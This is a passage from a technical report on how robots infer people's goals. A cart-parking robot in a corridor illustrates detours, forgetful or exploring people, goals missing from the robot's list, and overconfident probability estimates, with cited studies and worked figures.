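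In these tests, language models played users who had started the conversation with a request. A person walking down a corridor has requested nothing and may not want to tell a robot where they are going. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) penalizes a question most heavily right after the previous one and lowers the penalty over time, so the robot doesn't pester its partner. A robot in a busy corridor could follow that rule and still stop dozens of people a day to ask each of them one question.

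There is little evidence yet about how such interruptions affect people over time. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of systems that act without a specific request, finds that the evidence comes mainly from constructed examples, replayed data and short simulations. It recommends comparing each intervention with what would have happened if the system had stayed silent. For the cart robot, that would mean recording how often people reach their doors when it asks, when it waits and when it just parks.

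## What happens when the person errs, wanders or explores?

It helps for the robot to wait or ask when a person's first steps fit several doors. This is less likely to help when the steps point strongly to the wrong door, because nothing then prompts the robot to do either. Suppose a person heading for R first goes to read a noticeboard at (-2,0), two cells left of the start.

### Two steps the wrong way

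With equal priors and a $\beta$ of 1, the two recognisers from the earlier sections give these probabilities:

| What the person has done | Planner method (L, M, R) | Step by step (L, M, R) | Where the robot would park now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps left | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | Against R under both |
| Then two steps back | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.24 | Far bay (planner), against R (step by step) |
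| Then one step right | 0.11, 0.11, 0.78 | 0.14, 0.22, 0.64 | Against L under both |

The steps to the left are on a shortest route to L but add four moves for anyone going to M or R. Once the person has walked back, they have wasted four moves whichever door they are going to, so the planner method returns to equal thirds. The step-by-step method does not quite do so. Someone bound for L or M had only one good move at one point on this walk, and the Boltzmann rule gives each bad move there a probability of 0.10. Someone bound for R always had two good moves, which leaves 0.06 for each bad one, so R remains less likely than L or M.

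Under either method the robot soon rates R most likely, but it may already have acted. If it parked against R after the second step, it expected a total cost of 1.34. The actual cost is 11, because the person wanted the door it blocked. The robot can easily correct its probabilities, but it can unblock the door only if it is still close enough to move the cart.

Masters and Sardina use the example of a traveller who criss-crosses an airport to buy a newspaper, use the bathroom and get coffee. Their location-only formula ignores the path taken, so a detour doesn't affect its ranking of the boarding gates once the detour is over. During the detour, the effect on the ranking is not reduced at all, and that is when a robot in a hurry has to decide.

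### Four reasons for the same two steps

The Boltzmann rule treats every wasted step as noise, unrelated to the step before. Under this rule, a person heading for R takes two steps left about once in 280 walks, while a person heading for L does so about once in five. A recogniser that sees two steps left will therefore almost always favour L.

Real detours occur in runs because they have underlying causes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs among the systematic ways people depart from rationality. They cite earlier work in which repeated mistakes misled a recogniser that modelled errors only as random noise.

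Limited planning means the person knows where everything is but doesn't think far enough ahead. This rarely happens on an open floor, but in a building with locked doors someone may set off without the key and remember it halfway. A person with a false belief plans well from wrong information. If they think the office behind R is behind L, they will walk to L, open it and turn round. The robot, which gave L a probability of 0.93, predicted their walk correctly but misjudged what they needed.

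Exploring isn't a mistake. A visitor who doesn't know which door to take is sensible to read the notice first. Until they have read it, the best estimate for each door is still its prior, because walking to the notice gives no evidence of what it says. A recogniser that gives L a probability of 0.93 at that point has inferred a goal the visitor doesn't yet have.

The harm this does depends on where the information is. If the board stood behind the person, at (0,-1), one step towards it would waste two moves for every door, and the planner method would stay at equal thirds. The step-by-step method would give 0.28, 0.45 and 0.28, exactly what it gives after a step *up*. Only one move is good if the goal is M, so the method treats a step down as a more likely slip for M than for L or R. A robot using this method would close a door after the person had stepped away from all three.

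### Lowering confidence when behaviour looks odd

One response is to make the recogniser less confident when behaviour is strange. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula does the opposite. In their example, someone walks an optimal path towards one of three destinations, then starts walking in loops that return to the same cell. The loops give no information about the destination, yet the formula raises the probability of the leading destination with each one.

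Wasted steps can make the planner method more confident in the leading goal because of the 1 in the likelihood $1/(1+e^{\beta\Delta})$. The 1 stops any likelihood from rising above 1, which limits the leading goal more than the others. Wasted steps increase $\Delta$ for every goal, so the exponential grows, the 1 matters less, and the leading goal's probability rises. Masters and Sardina prove that this happens whenever one course of action is more wasteful than another by the same amount for every goal. In the corridor, if the person paces one cell away from the noticeboard and back, the planner method raises L from 0.93 to 0.96.

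Their replacement has two parts. It drops the 1, and it computes $\beta$ from the person's behaviour. The rationality measure compares the cheapest cost of reaching each goal from the start, $c(g)$, with the cheapest cost given the observed actions, $c(g,O)$, and takes the most favourable ratio:

$$RM = \max_g \frac{c(g)}{c(g,O)}, \qquad P(g \mid O) \propto e^{-\beta\,\Delta(g,O)} \text{ with } \beta = RM^{\gamma}$$

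The measure is 1 if the person is on a cheapest route to at least one goal, and it falls as they waste effort on all of them. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly confidence drops. Here are the probabilities of the leading destination in the looping example, with $\gamma$ at 2:

| Visit to the same cell | Ramírez and Geffner's formula, $\beta$ = 0.1 | Self-adjusting formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.42 | 0.98 |
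| 2nd | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 3rd | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 10th | 0.48 | 0.34 |

They also tested a zigzag path. With a $\beta$ of 1, the original formula gave one destination a probability of 0.98 and, a few turns later, gave another 0.995. The self-adjusting formula swung too, but only to 0.63 and 0.60, and by the end of the zigzag its probabilities for the three destinations were within 0.07 of each other.

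The new formula makes things slightly worse for the person at the noticeboard. Two steps left are on a cheapest route to L, so the rationality measure is 1 and L gets 0.96. The measure falls only when behaviour is wasteful for every goal on the list, so a detour that happens to point at another listed door looks rational. Masters and Sardina's cooking example shows the same problem. Someone who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup, and who takes out a frying pan, then peels potatoes, then opens a can of soup, is wasting effort whichever dish they want. If they only peel potatoes and fill a pan with water, an observer can't tell whether they are making potatoes or taking a poor route to soup.

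Pacing lowers the new formula's confidence. One turn at the board brings L down from 0.96 to 0.83. But with $\gamma$ at 2, the person would have to pace back and forth nine times before R reached 0.3 and the robot chose the bay.

The lowered confidence also lasts too long. Suppose the person returns from the board and walks straight towards R. When they are one step from the door, the original formula gives R a probability of 0.96, while the self-adjusting one gives it 0.68, with 0.16 each for L and M. A robot with a caring coefficient of 10 would close L under either formula. With a coefficient of 25, where the line is at 0.12, a robot using the self-adjusting formula would still make the long trip to the bay. Masters and Sardina leave open how a recogniser should regain confidence in someone who seems to be back on track. *Expecting the unexpected* (Masters and Sardiña, 2021), their later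 journal version, strengthens a different result. With the new formula, the location-only method matches the slower methods' probabilities as well as their rankings.

Wasteful movement may not always be a reason to lower confidence in an inferred goal. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments in which people often identified the goal quickly and correctly from motions that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones. A person who swings wide towards R wastes steps but makes their destination clear, and a recogniser that treats all wasted movement alike loses that evidence.

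### People who plan only a little way ahead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build mistakes into their model of the person. The simulated person searches for a plan, slightly at random, but gives up after examining a limited number of situations. The limit is redrawn each time from a distribution in which middling values are most likely. The person then acts on the partial plan that looked best. Because the randomness is in the planning, a bad plan produces a run of connected steps, as real detours do.

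They tested this in a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key opens one door and is then used up. In one case, the person heads off with a key and has to turn back for a second one. The program at first rates the yellow gem as the more likely goal, then switches to the blue one when the person turns back. In another, the person uses their first key on a door that brings them nearer the blue gem, without realizing they had to collect two other keys first. They can no longer reach the gem, but the program still identifies it as their goal.

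Ramírez and Geffner's formula can't recognize a goal that the person's actions have made unreachable. Once no plan that includes the observed actions reaches the blue gem, the formula gives that goal an infinite cost and a likelihood of 0, even though the person was trying to get the gem. If an agent rewarded for others' expected return relied on this formula and had a spare key to leave behind, it would leave the key at the wrong door.

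Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with a recogniser that applies the Boltzmann rule to single moves, as in the corridor. Computing good values for every situation took too long in three of the four test domains, so they also tested a second version of this recogniser that was told in advance which situations the person would pass through, an unfair advantage. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the walk or plan.

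| Domain | Possible goals | Limited planner, ¼ seen | Boltzmann with advance knowledge, ¼ seen | Limited planner, ¾ seen | Boltzmann with advance knowledge, ¾ seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Words | 5 | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

In three domains, the limited planner does better than the favoured baseline early on, when a robot with a cart needs the answer, but worse later. Without advance knowledge, the Boltzmann recogniser did no better than chance in the maze and on the server attacks.

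The simulated people's mistakes in these tests came from the same model, with the same settings, that the program used to interpret them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore varied the settings and also tested five real people, who completed 30 problems each in two of the domains. After three quarters of the actions, the program ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time on the word problems for the real people, compared with 73% and 87% for simulated people who matched the model. The worst mismatches reduced these rates to 53% and 43%. The results are encouraging, but with only five real people, this is a pilot study.

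Eight other people watched ten of the maze walks, six of them inefficient or failed, and guessed the goal every few steps. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the limited planner's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann recogniser's. On the walk with the second key, the Boltzmann recogniser wrongly kept a high probability on the yellow gem after the person had turned back, because the Boltzmann rule treats undoing one's own steps as a fairly likely kind of noise. The second row of the corridor table shows the same weakness, with L still ahead of R after the person has undone both steps.

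### What the person remembers

People sometimes take detours because they have forgotten something. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone who looks for a phone in several unlikely places because their memory of where they left it has decayed. The search makes sense given what they remember.

The paper tests this in a T-shaped maze. A simulated person starts in a hallway with a room at the bottom and two arms at the top. An object in the room shows which arm is correct. The person can see only the cells next to them. With perfect memory, they take one step down, see the object and walk to the correct arm. The simulation then gives each remembered sighting a fixed chance of being forgotten at every step. At 40%, the person looks at the object several times before leaving. At 70%, they set off, forget, and go back to check. At 100%, they pick an arm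 at random without looking at the object.

They are all doing the best they can with the memory they have. An observer who knew which arm was correct would see a person walk away from it, walk towards it and turn back.

Zhu and colleagues' program estimates the decay rate and the person's current false belief together from the actions alone. It keeps a set of possible rates and, for each rate, a set of possible memories, and gives more weight to those that would have produced the observed action. The error in the estimated rate fell by 90% after 45 steps. Different memories can lead to similar behaviour, though, and in one run where the true rate was 0.4, the program could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for some time.

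An assistant built on these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and to give directions to those who forgot almost immediately. It usually gave reminders just before the turn. Such reminders may be a simple way for a considerate robot to help a person with a false belief, if the robot can recognise that the belief is false.

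However, the assistant already knew which arm was right, the layout of the maze and the form that forgetting takes, so it only had to estimate one number. A robot in the corridor would have to infer both the goal and the false belief from about six steps. The 45 steps are several trips through the maze, so the method suits a robot that meets the same person every day better than one that meets a visitor once. Zhu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users.

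### Learning the detours from past walks

The robot can also learn how people get to each place without explaining why they take detours. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the northeast or their workplace to the southeast. Starting east is equally efficient for both, so a recogniser that uses only distances can't tell where the person is going. But this person likes to walk to the shop through a park to the north, so if they start east, they are probably going to work.

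GRAIL learns a separate model of behaviour for each goal from recorded examples, then picks the goal whose model best predicts the observed steps. On a small grid with two goals and walkers with a habit like this one, it identified the goal perfectly after 20% to 40% of the walk. A recogniser that had learned efficient routes by trial and error performed at about chance, scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

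With six possible goals and clumsy walkers, three versions of GRAIL scored 0.42 to 0.47 after a tenth of the walk, compared with 0.31 for a recogniser that expected efficient walkers. After three tenths, they scored 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.57. The recogniser that expected efficiency usually had a small lead when the walkers were efficient and there were only two or four goals. However, the clumsiness was mild. Elhadad and colleagues made the walkers turn round and back before each move but didn't change their paths, so no walker took a detour.

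A rough calculation shows how such records could change the robot's estimate in the corridor. Suppose that one in six of the people bound for each door goes to the noticeboard first, and that the rest pick a shortest route at random. Only 1 in 15 of the shortest routes to L starts with two steps left, so after those two steps R has a probability of 0.3, which puts the robot at the point where it would use the bay. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives R a probability of 0.03 because it assigns the two steps a likelihood of one half for someone going to L, although few people may walk there that way.

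The result depends on local habits. If half the people bound for L go left all the way before they turn up, 60% of everyone else would have to be notice readers to bring R up to 0.3. A robot can learn these habits by watching the corridor for a few weeks, but no general formula can supply them.

GRAIL currently wouldn't give the robot the probability it needs, because it outputs only its best guess at the goal. Elhadad and colleagues mention calibrated scores as a possible improvement, but calibration requires examples in which each walker's actual goal is known.

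### Can behaviour alone separate a goal from a mistake?

All these methods rely on something besides the observed behaviour, whether a limit on planning, a form of forgetting or a labelled record. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is necessary because behaviour alone can't show which part of it comes from what a person wants and which part from how badly they pursue it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so without assumptions about the planner every reward function remains possible. To simplify the problem, they suppose that the observer already knows what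 the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, and most of the paper is about why that fails. Three very simple explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always does what they want.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always does what they least want.

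Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation, such as that someone wants $R$ but is forgetful, has to describe both the wants and the forgetting, so it is likely to be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one. If a planner $p$ with reward $R$ produces some behaviour, then a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given produces the same behaviour when given $-R$.

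Setting $\beta$ to -1 in the corridor gives the mirror image, a person who prefers *longer* routes. After two steps left, the planner method then gives L a probability of 0.20 and M and R 0.40 each, so the robot would close L instead of R. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the argument, compares this to two theories of physics that make identical predictions. No evidence will ever change their relative probability, and it doesn't matter which of them we use for predictions. But the choice between the two accounts of the person matters for the robot, because they lead it to block different doors.

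Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if a machine has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

The paper acknowledges some of the argument's limits. The simplicity of an explanation depends on the language in which it is written, and the claim is false for a sufficiently artificial language. The main result is therefore informal and depends on which languages count as reasonable. The argument also assumes an observer that allows every conceivable goal and planner, whereas a robot that considers only three doors as possible goals and assumes a positive $\beta$ has excluded nearly all of these possibilities before the person moves.

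Armstrong and Mindermann call that exclusion a normative assumption, one that the observer can't deduce from observation and has to supply. They suggest looking for such assumptions in how people judge each other. We often agree about who is being irrational, so we must share some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong.

A natural assumption for the corridor is that the person wanted the door they finally open. This rules out a person who prefers long routes, and it lets the robot label its own records and so learn how people who read notices walk. The assumption fails when someone opens L thinking it leads to the office behind R, though a robot that sees them come straight out again could learn to discount that visit. Zhu and colleagues make a narrower assumption, that the person's only flaw is that their memories fade at a constant rate. In that case their behaviour does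 reveal the rate, and the average error was below 0.01 after 100 steps.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to recognise how people fail and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired". Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that a robot can't learn this by watching alone, however long it watches. Asking the person doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume that people know where they are going and are willing to say. That is usually a safe assumption in a corridor, except with a visitor who is still on the way to the noticeboard to find out where to go.

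## What happens when the real goal is not on the agent's list?

A visitor may learn from the noticeboard that the office they want is not behind any of the three doors. Suppose the corridor has a fourth door, D, at (4,0), four cells to the right of where people start. The designers forgot it when they listed the places people go. The robot's model includes the spot in front of D only as a place to leave the cart, at a cost of 1, the same as the spots against L and R. A cart left there stops D from opening.

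If D is not on the agent's list, the agent can't recognize that someone is going there. Waiting longer or modelling detours better doesn't help, because all the methods so far only divide probability among the listed goals.

### An assumption in the definition

Recognisers based on planning rely on the true goal being on the list of candidates. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018), in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, drop several other assumptions but keep this one. Their recogniser doesn't need a correct model of what people's actions do. The observer may not know, for example, whether lighting a gas burner requires pressing a spark button. With $K$ doubtful details like this, there are $2^K$ possible models, and the recogniser has to work without information about which is right. But their definition of the problem still requires the candidates to include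 the correct goal. They built their tests by deleting information about actions from existing problems, and kept the true goal among the candidates.

### Becoming certain of the wrong door

Bayes' rule divides each goal's score by the total for all the goals on the list, so the probabilities add up to 1 even if every goal explains the person's behaviour badly. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) make the general point in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that when the prior puts all its probability inside a model, the posterior does too, even if the truth lies outside it.

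Here are the planner method's results for someone who walks straight to D, with equal priors and a $\beta$ of 1:

| Steps to the right | Probability of R | Likelihood of those steps for someone going to R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

After four steps the person is standing at D. Somebody going to R has no reason to be there, and the likelihood of these steps given R has dropped to about one in fifty. But their likelihood given either L or M is about one in 3,000, so the robot is now more certain of R than it was when the steps fitted R.

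In 1966, the statistician R. H. Berk worked out where such a belief ends up as evidence accumulates. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) describes his result for independent observations that all come from the same source. The posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that come closest to the truth, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,f_g) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{f_g(x)}$$

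Here $p(x)$ is how often an observation $x$ really occurs, and $f_g(x)$ is how often it is predicted to occur if $g$ is the goal. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are perfect, and large if common observations were predicted to be rare.

Suppose the same person walks straight to D every morning. The divergence for each goal is then minus the logarithm of its likelihood, which is 4.0 for R and 8.0 for L and M. D would have a divergence of 0.13, but it isn't on the list, so R has the lowest. Each morning multiplies the odds of R against L or M by about 54, so after two mornings a robot that assumes the person has one regular destination gives R a probability of 0.999.

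The mornings fit Berk's conditions better than the steps of a single walk do, because the steps depend on one another. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) reports that the result also holds for dependent actions if their frequencies eventually settle. Four steps are far too few for a long-run theorem to apply, but the table shows the same drift towards the nearest listed goal.

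### The door that always closes

Parking in front of D has an expected cost of 1 + 10 × 0 = 1, because the robot assigns zero probability to any goal that isn't on its list. Parking against L or R has an expected cost of 1 plus ten times that door's probability, which is always more. So the robot parks in front of D whatever the person does, even if they are reaching for the handle. The worst-case rule leads to the same choice, because it covers only the goals on the list.

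A robot that cared about nobody would close D less often. It could park in any of three places at a cost of 1 and would have no reason to prefer one, so if it chose at random it would close D one time in three. The considerate robot closes D every time because it is protecting L and R.

Klassen and colleagues warn about this in their paper's ethical statement. They write that a robot that preserves other agents' ability to reach a certain set of goals could disrupt the environment further and prevent goals that nobody had taken into account. They mention that the list could include all possible goals, but their definition requires a finite list, and their planner has to look for a way to achieve every goal on it. The robot also needs a way to describe each goal. In their example, it has to be able to tell whether a vase is broken. If the robot's map shows D as a stretch of wall, no list made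 from that map can include it.

The robot can't learn about D by watching which doors people use either, because the cart is always in front of it.

### Adding "something else" to the list

The designers could add a catch-all goal, "something else", with a prior of 0.1, leaving 0.3 each for L, M and R. The robot still has to decide which option to keep open for the new goal. D is the only unlisted place it knows it can block, so it can assign the whole 0.1 to D.

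Before the person moves, parking in front of D has an expected cost of 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, compared with 4 for the far bay or for parking against L or R, so the robot still closes D. If it knew of five such places, each would get a prior of 0.02 and be even less safe. The robot leaves D open at the start only if the catch-all has a prior above 0.25, and then it closes L or R instead.

Once the person moves, the catch-all needs a likelihood, but it has no route from which to calculate one. A simple choice is 0.5 whatever the person does, which is the value Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives when the actions are not evidence for or against a goal. As the person walks to D, the catch-all's probability rises with each step, from 0.18 to 0.24, 0.57 and 0.90. After the first step, L is less likely than D, so the robot parks against L and the person can open D.

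The result is worse for the person who walked two steps left to the noticeboard and then back. With only three goals on the list, the planner method returned to equal thirds. The likelihood had fallen to 0.018 for every door, but dividing by the total hid this. With the catch-all on the list, its probability rises to 0.76, and L, M and R get 0.08 each. The robot now leaves D alone and parks against L or R, at an expected cost of 1.8. This person was going to R, so if the robot picks between the two at random, there is an even chance that it closes the door they want.

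A fixed likelihood of 0.5 also tends to keep the probability of the catch-all high, because the likelihood is the same whatever the person does. When the person has left the noticeboard and is one step from R, "something else" still has a probability of 0.90. The designers could instead model a person with an unknown goal as moving at random, with a probability of 0.25 for each direction. With the step-by-step method, the catch-all then rises to only 0.31 after the walk to the noticeboard and back. L and M have 0.26 each and R has 0.16, so the robot closes R. The designers have no data for choosing between 0.76 and 0.31, because they know nothing about the goals of the people they are modelling.

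Whatever likelihood they choose, the probabilities must add up to 1. With a caring coefficient of 10, the robot uses the far bay only if every door it could close has a probability of at least 0.3. L, R and D together then need at least 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for M. Four such doors would need at least 1.2, so the robot would never use the bay. Raising the coefficient to 25 lowers the threshold to 0.12, but nine doors would again rule out the bay. Adding goals to the list therefore makes the robot less willing to go out of its way for any of them.

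This is reasonable for a single passer-by, who is less likely to want any particular door the more doors there are. But the least popular door is usually the same one every day. If 5% of the people in the building work behind door D, the robot can be right about how rarely people go there and still lock the same people out every morning.

The worst-case rule avoids the problem of small probabilities because it would protect D if the catch-all had any probability above zero. But if "something else" could be any goal, somebody might need the far bay too, and the robot would have no acceptable place to leave its cart.

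### Noticing that nothing fits

In the corridor, every goal on the list had a low likelihood, which was the sign of trouble. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues built a robot that checks for this sign (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020). They argue that even methods that track uncertainty only estimate which hypothesis is right, when they should also check whether any of them is.

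Their robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table while a person shows it how, or pushes it when it goes wrong. The robot assumes that the person cares about some mixture of three things: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. It infers the rationality parameter $\beta$ together with the mixture instead of fixing $\beta$ beforehand. If one mixture explains the person's behaviour well, the robot gives it a high probability with a high $\beta$. If every mixture fits best with a $\beta$ near 0, which describes someone acting at random, the robot concludes that it doesn't understand what the person wants.

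Twelve people first guided the arm to keep the cup away from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ for the correct mixture. The people then guided the arm to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't among the three things the robot knew about. The robot's belief spread over all the mixtures, with $\beta$ at the bottom of its range.

When a person pushes the arm during a task, the robot has to react at once, so it uses a quicker estimate:

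$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the person's effort. Someone who pushes straight down to bring the cup nearer the table wastes no effort, so the estimate is high. Someone who twists the robot's arm to level the cup also moves it a little towards the table, but very inefficiently, so the estimate is low.

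Bobu and colleagues tested this estimate on 12 more people, and it was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot that either estimated $\beta$ or kept it fixed. The version that estimated $\beta$ ended up closer to the behaviour participants were trying to teach when the robot didn't know about the feature (p = 0.001), but not significantly closer when it did. When it didn't know about the feature, the robot still didn't learn what people wanted, but it learned fewer wrong lessons because it largely ignored pushes it couldn't explain.

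The same test works in the corridor after three steps towards D. All three listed doors then have a positive cost difference, so each fits best with a $\beta$ of 0, and the robot can tell that something is wrong. It can't tell after two steps, because those steps are on a shortest route to R. Bobu and colleagues had the same problem with the arm. From a different starting position, some of the people who were protecting their clothes also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. The researchers expect this to happen more often as the set of hypotheses grows richer, because a richer set can explain almost anything. They suggest collecting much more input from the person, until no single hypothesis fits all of it.

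The person returning from the noticeboard sets off the same alarm, since all three cost differences are 4, although their goal is on the list. A low $\beta$ therefore doesn't distinguish a missing goal from a detour, or settle what the robot should do. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask, or dismiss the input and carry on. When every hypothesis has a $\beta$ of 0, their formula returns to the prior. The cart robot's prior gives D no weight, so the robot would park in front of D whether it dismissed the evidence or returned to the prior. The alarm helps the person only if it triggers something that doesn't depend on the list, such as a question or a trip to the far bay.

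### A list of what the person could have done

The step-by-step method also uses a list of the moves available to the person. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when this list is wrong. In its example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

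Suppose crates stand on both sides of the person at (0,0), who can then only go up or down. A step up is equally good evidence for L, M and R, and the correct probability for each is one third. A robot that doesn't know about the crates still thinks the person chose not to go left or right. It gives L, M and R probabilities of 0.28, 0.45 and 0.28, and parks against a door at a true expected cost of 4.33, when it could have parked in the bay at a cost of 4.

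Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picks the best route from a limited set. The robot observes the route, assumes the person chose from a different set, and infers how much the person cares about avoiding lava and finishing quickly. The person's true preferences are always among the robot's hypotheses, so any error comes from assuming the wrong set of routes. The table shows how much reward the robot loses by acting on the resulting belief instead of the one it would have reached with the correct set. Each row covers 24 cases.

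| The robot's list of routes | Was the best route open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means that the wrong list helped by chance. The median loss was 0 in all five groups, so the error usually didn't change the robot's behaviour. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These can happen when the person has only bad routes available and picks the least bad one, while the robot's list contains that route and several better ones. The robot sees the person take what looks like the longest route with the most lava and infers that they like lava.

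Freedman and colleagues advise designers to make the list of choices too long rather than too short, because that makes the case in the last row less likely. This advice applies on average, but not in every case. In the crates example, the robot's list was too long, and the robot mistook a move the person had to make for a decision.

If a person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can tell that its list of choices is wrong and switch to a safe default behaviour. It can't detect a missing goal this way, because walking to D is unlikely for somebody who wants R, but still possible.

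### Writing the list along the way

A recogniser can also start without a list and think up possible goals as it watches. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as a model of how people infer goals. It used the game of guessing what word somebody is spelling with lettered blocks, but without a list of candidates. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks.

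Their program guesses words by completing the partial ones on the table, using statistics about which letters tend to follow each other. It then checks each guess by inverse planning. If someone puts I on top of N and K, the program may propose *pink*. If they then put T on top of P, *pink* becomes unlikely, because the person would have to take the T off to use the P. The program drops unlikely guesses, adds new ones and never keeps more than a fixed number.

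A hundred people each played 8 of the 16 puzzles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the players' guesses with the program's on an overlap scale from 0 to 1. The program scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for an exact calculation over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for guessing completions without checking them. The differences are small, and one half of the players matched the other half at only 0.44.

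The version that kept only two guesses at a time matched people most closely. It gave the true word an average probability of 0.15, compared with about 0.18 for versions that kept more guesses. It also got stuck in the way people did. In one puzzle designed to mislead, both favoured *atom* and *custom* because of the early moves.

Two guesses may be enough to understand somebody, but they would be a poor basis for protecting them, because every other goal has a probability of 0, as D did for the cart robot. The program also can't propose anything outside its dictionary, such as a surname. It relies on knowing which partial results usually go together, such as a boiled kettle and tea, so it will tend to miss goals that are unusual for the place.

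In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes possible goals in ordinary sentences during a conversation instead of choosing from a fixed list. The user may ask for cake ingredients, then mention that the cake is for 12 people, then that it can't contain dairy. The model removes goals that no longer fit and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs and counting how often each wins.

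They tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the 20 candidates were rephrasings of the five answer choices, so the right answer was always among them. In the other, the model wrote ten candidates itself. The table shows how often each method got the right answer.

| Method | Right answer among the candidates | Model writes the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing candidates in pairs | 100% | 33% |
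| Asking the model for the likeliest | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Asking the model for probabilities | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answering without candidates | n/a | 37% |

The same ranking method went from answering every question correctly to answering one in three correctly when the answer was no longer guaranteed to be on the list. Careful ranking had a large advantage with that guarantee and none without it. The test used 30 questions about science rather than about people's intentions, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to real goals. But nearly all the recognisers in this report were tested under the conditions in the first column, and the conditions in the second are closer to those in a corridor or a kitchen.

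Ma and colleagues also tested the whole system on grocery shopping, household tasks and programming. In each domain, at least one version matched or beat systems that kept no explicit list of goals, at a slightly higher cost. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring, although human raters largely agreed with the scores in the two domains they checked.

The users in these tests want the system to understand them, and they correct it when it goes wrong. A bystander hasn't said anything, so a cart robot would have to build its list of possible goals from what it can see. It could start with every door on the building's floor plan, which would add D. The list would still leave out the goal of someone who has dropped an earring in the corridor and needs to search the floor, including under the cart.

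## Why does the agent become too sure, and what does it cost others?

A robot can have every door on its list and still misjudge how likely each one is, which is a different mistake from guessing the wrong door. After a person takes one step up, the robot's best guess is M, with a probability of 0.47. That probability already allows for the guess being wrong more than half the time. The robot has misjudged it only if the share of people who go to M after taking that step is far from 47%.

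In the noticeboard example, by contrast, the planner method correctly picks the most likely door but gives it too high a probability. Suppose again that one in six of the people bound for each door reads the notice first, and that the rest pick a shortest route at random. Of the people who take two steps left, 40% are going to L, 30% to M and 30% to R. The planner method gives L a probability of 0.93 and R only 0.03.

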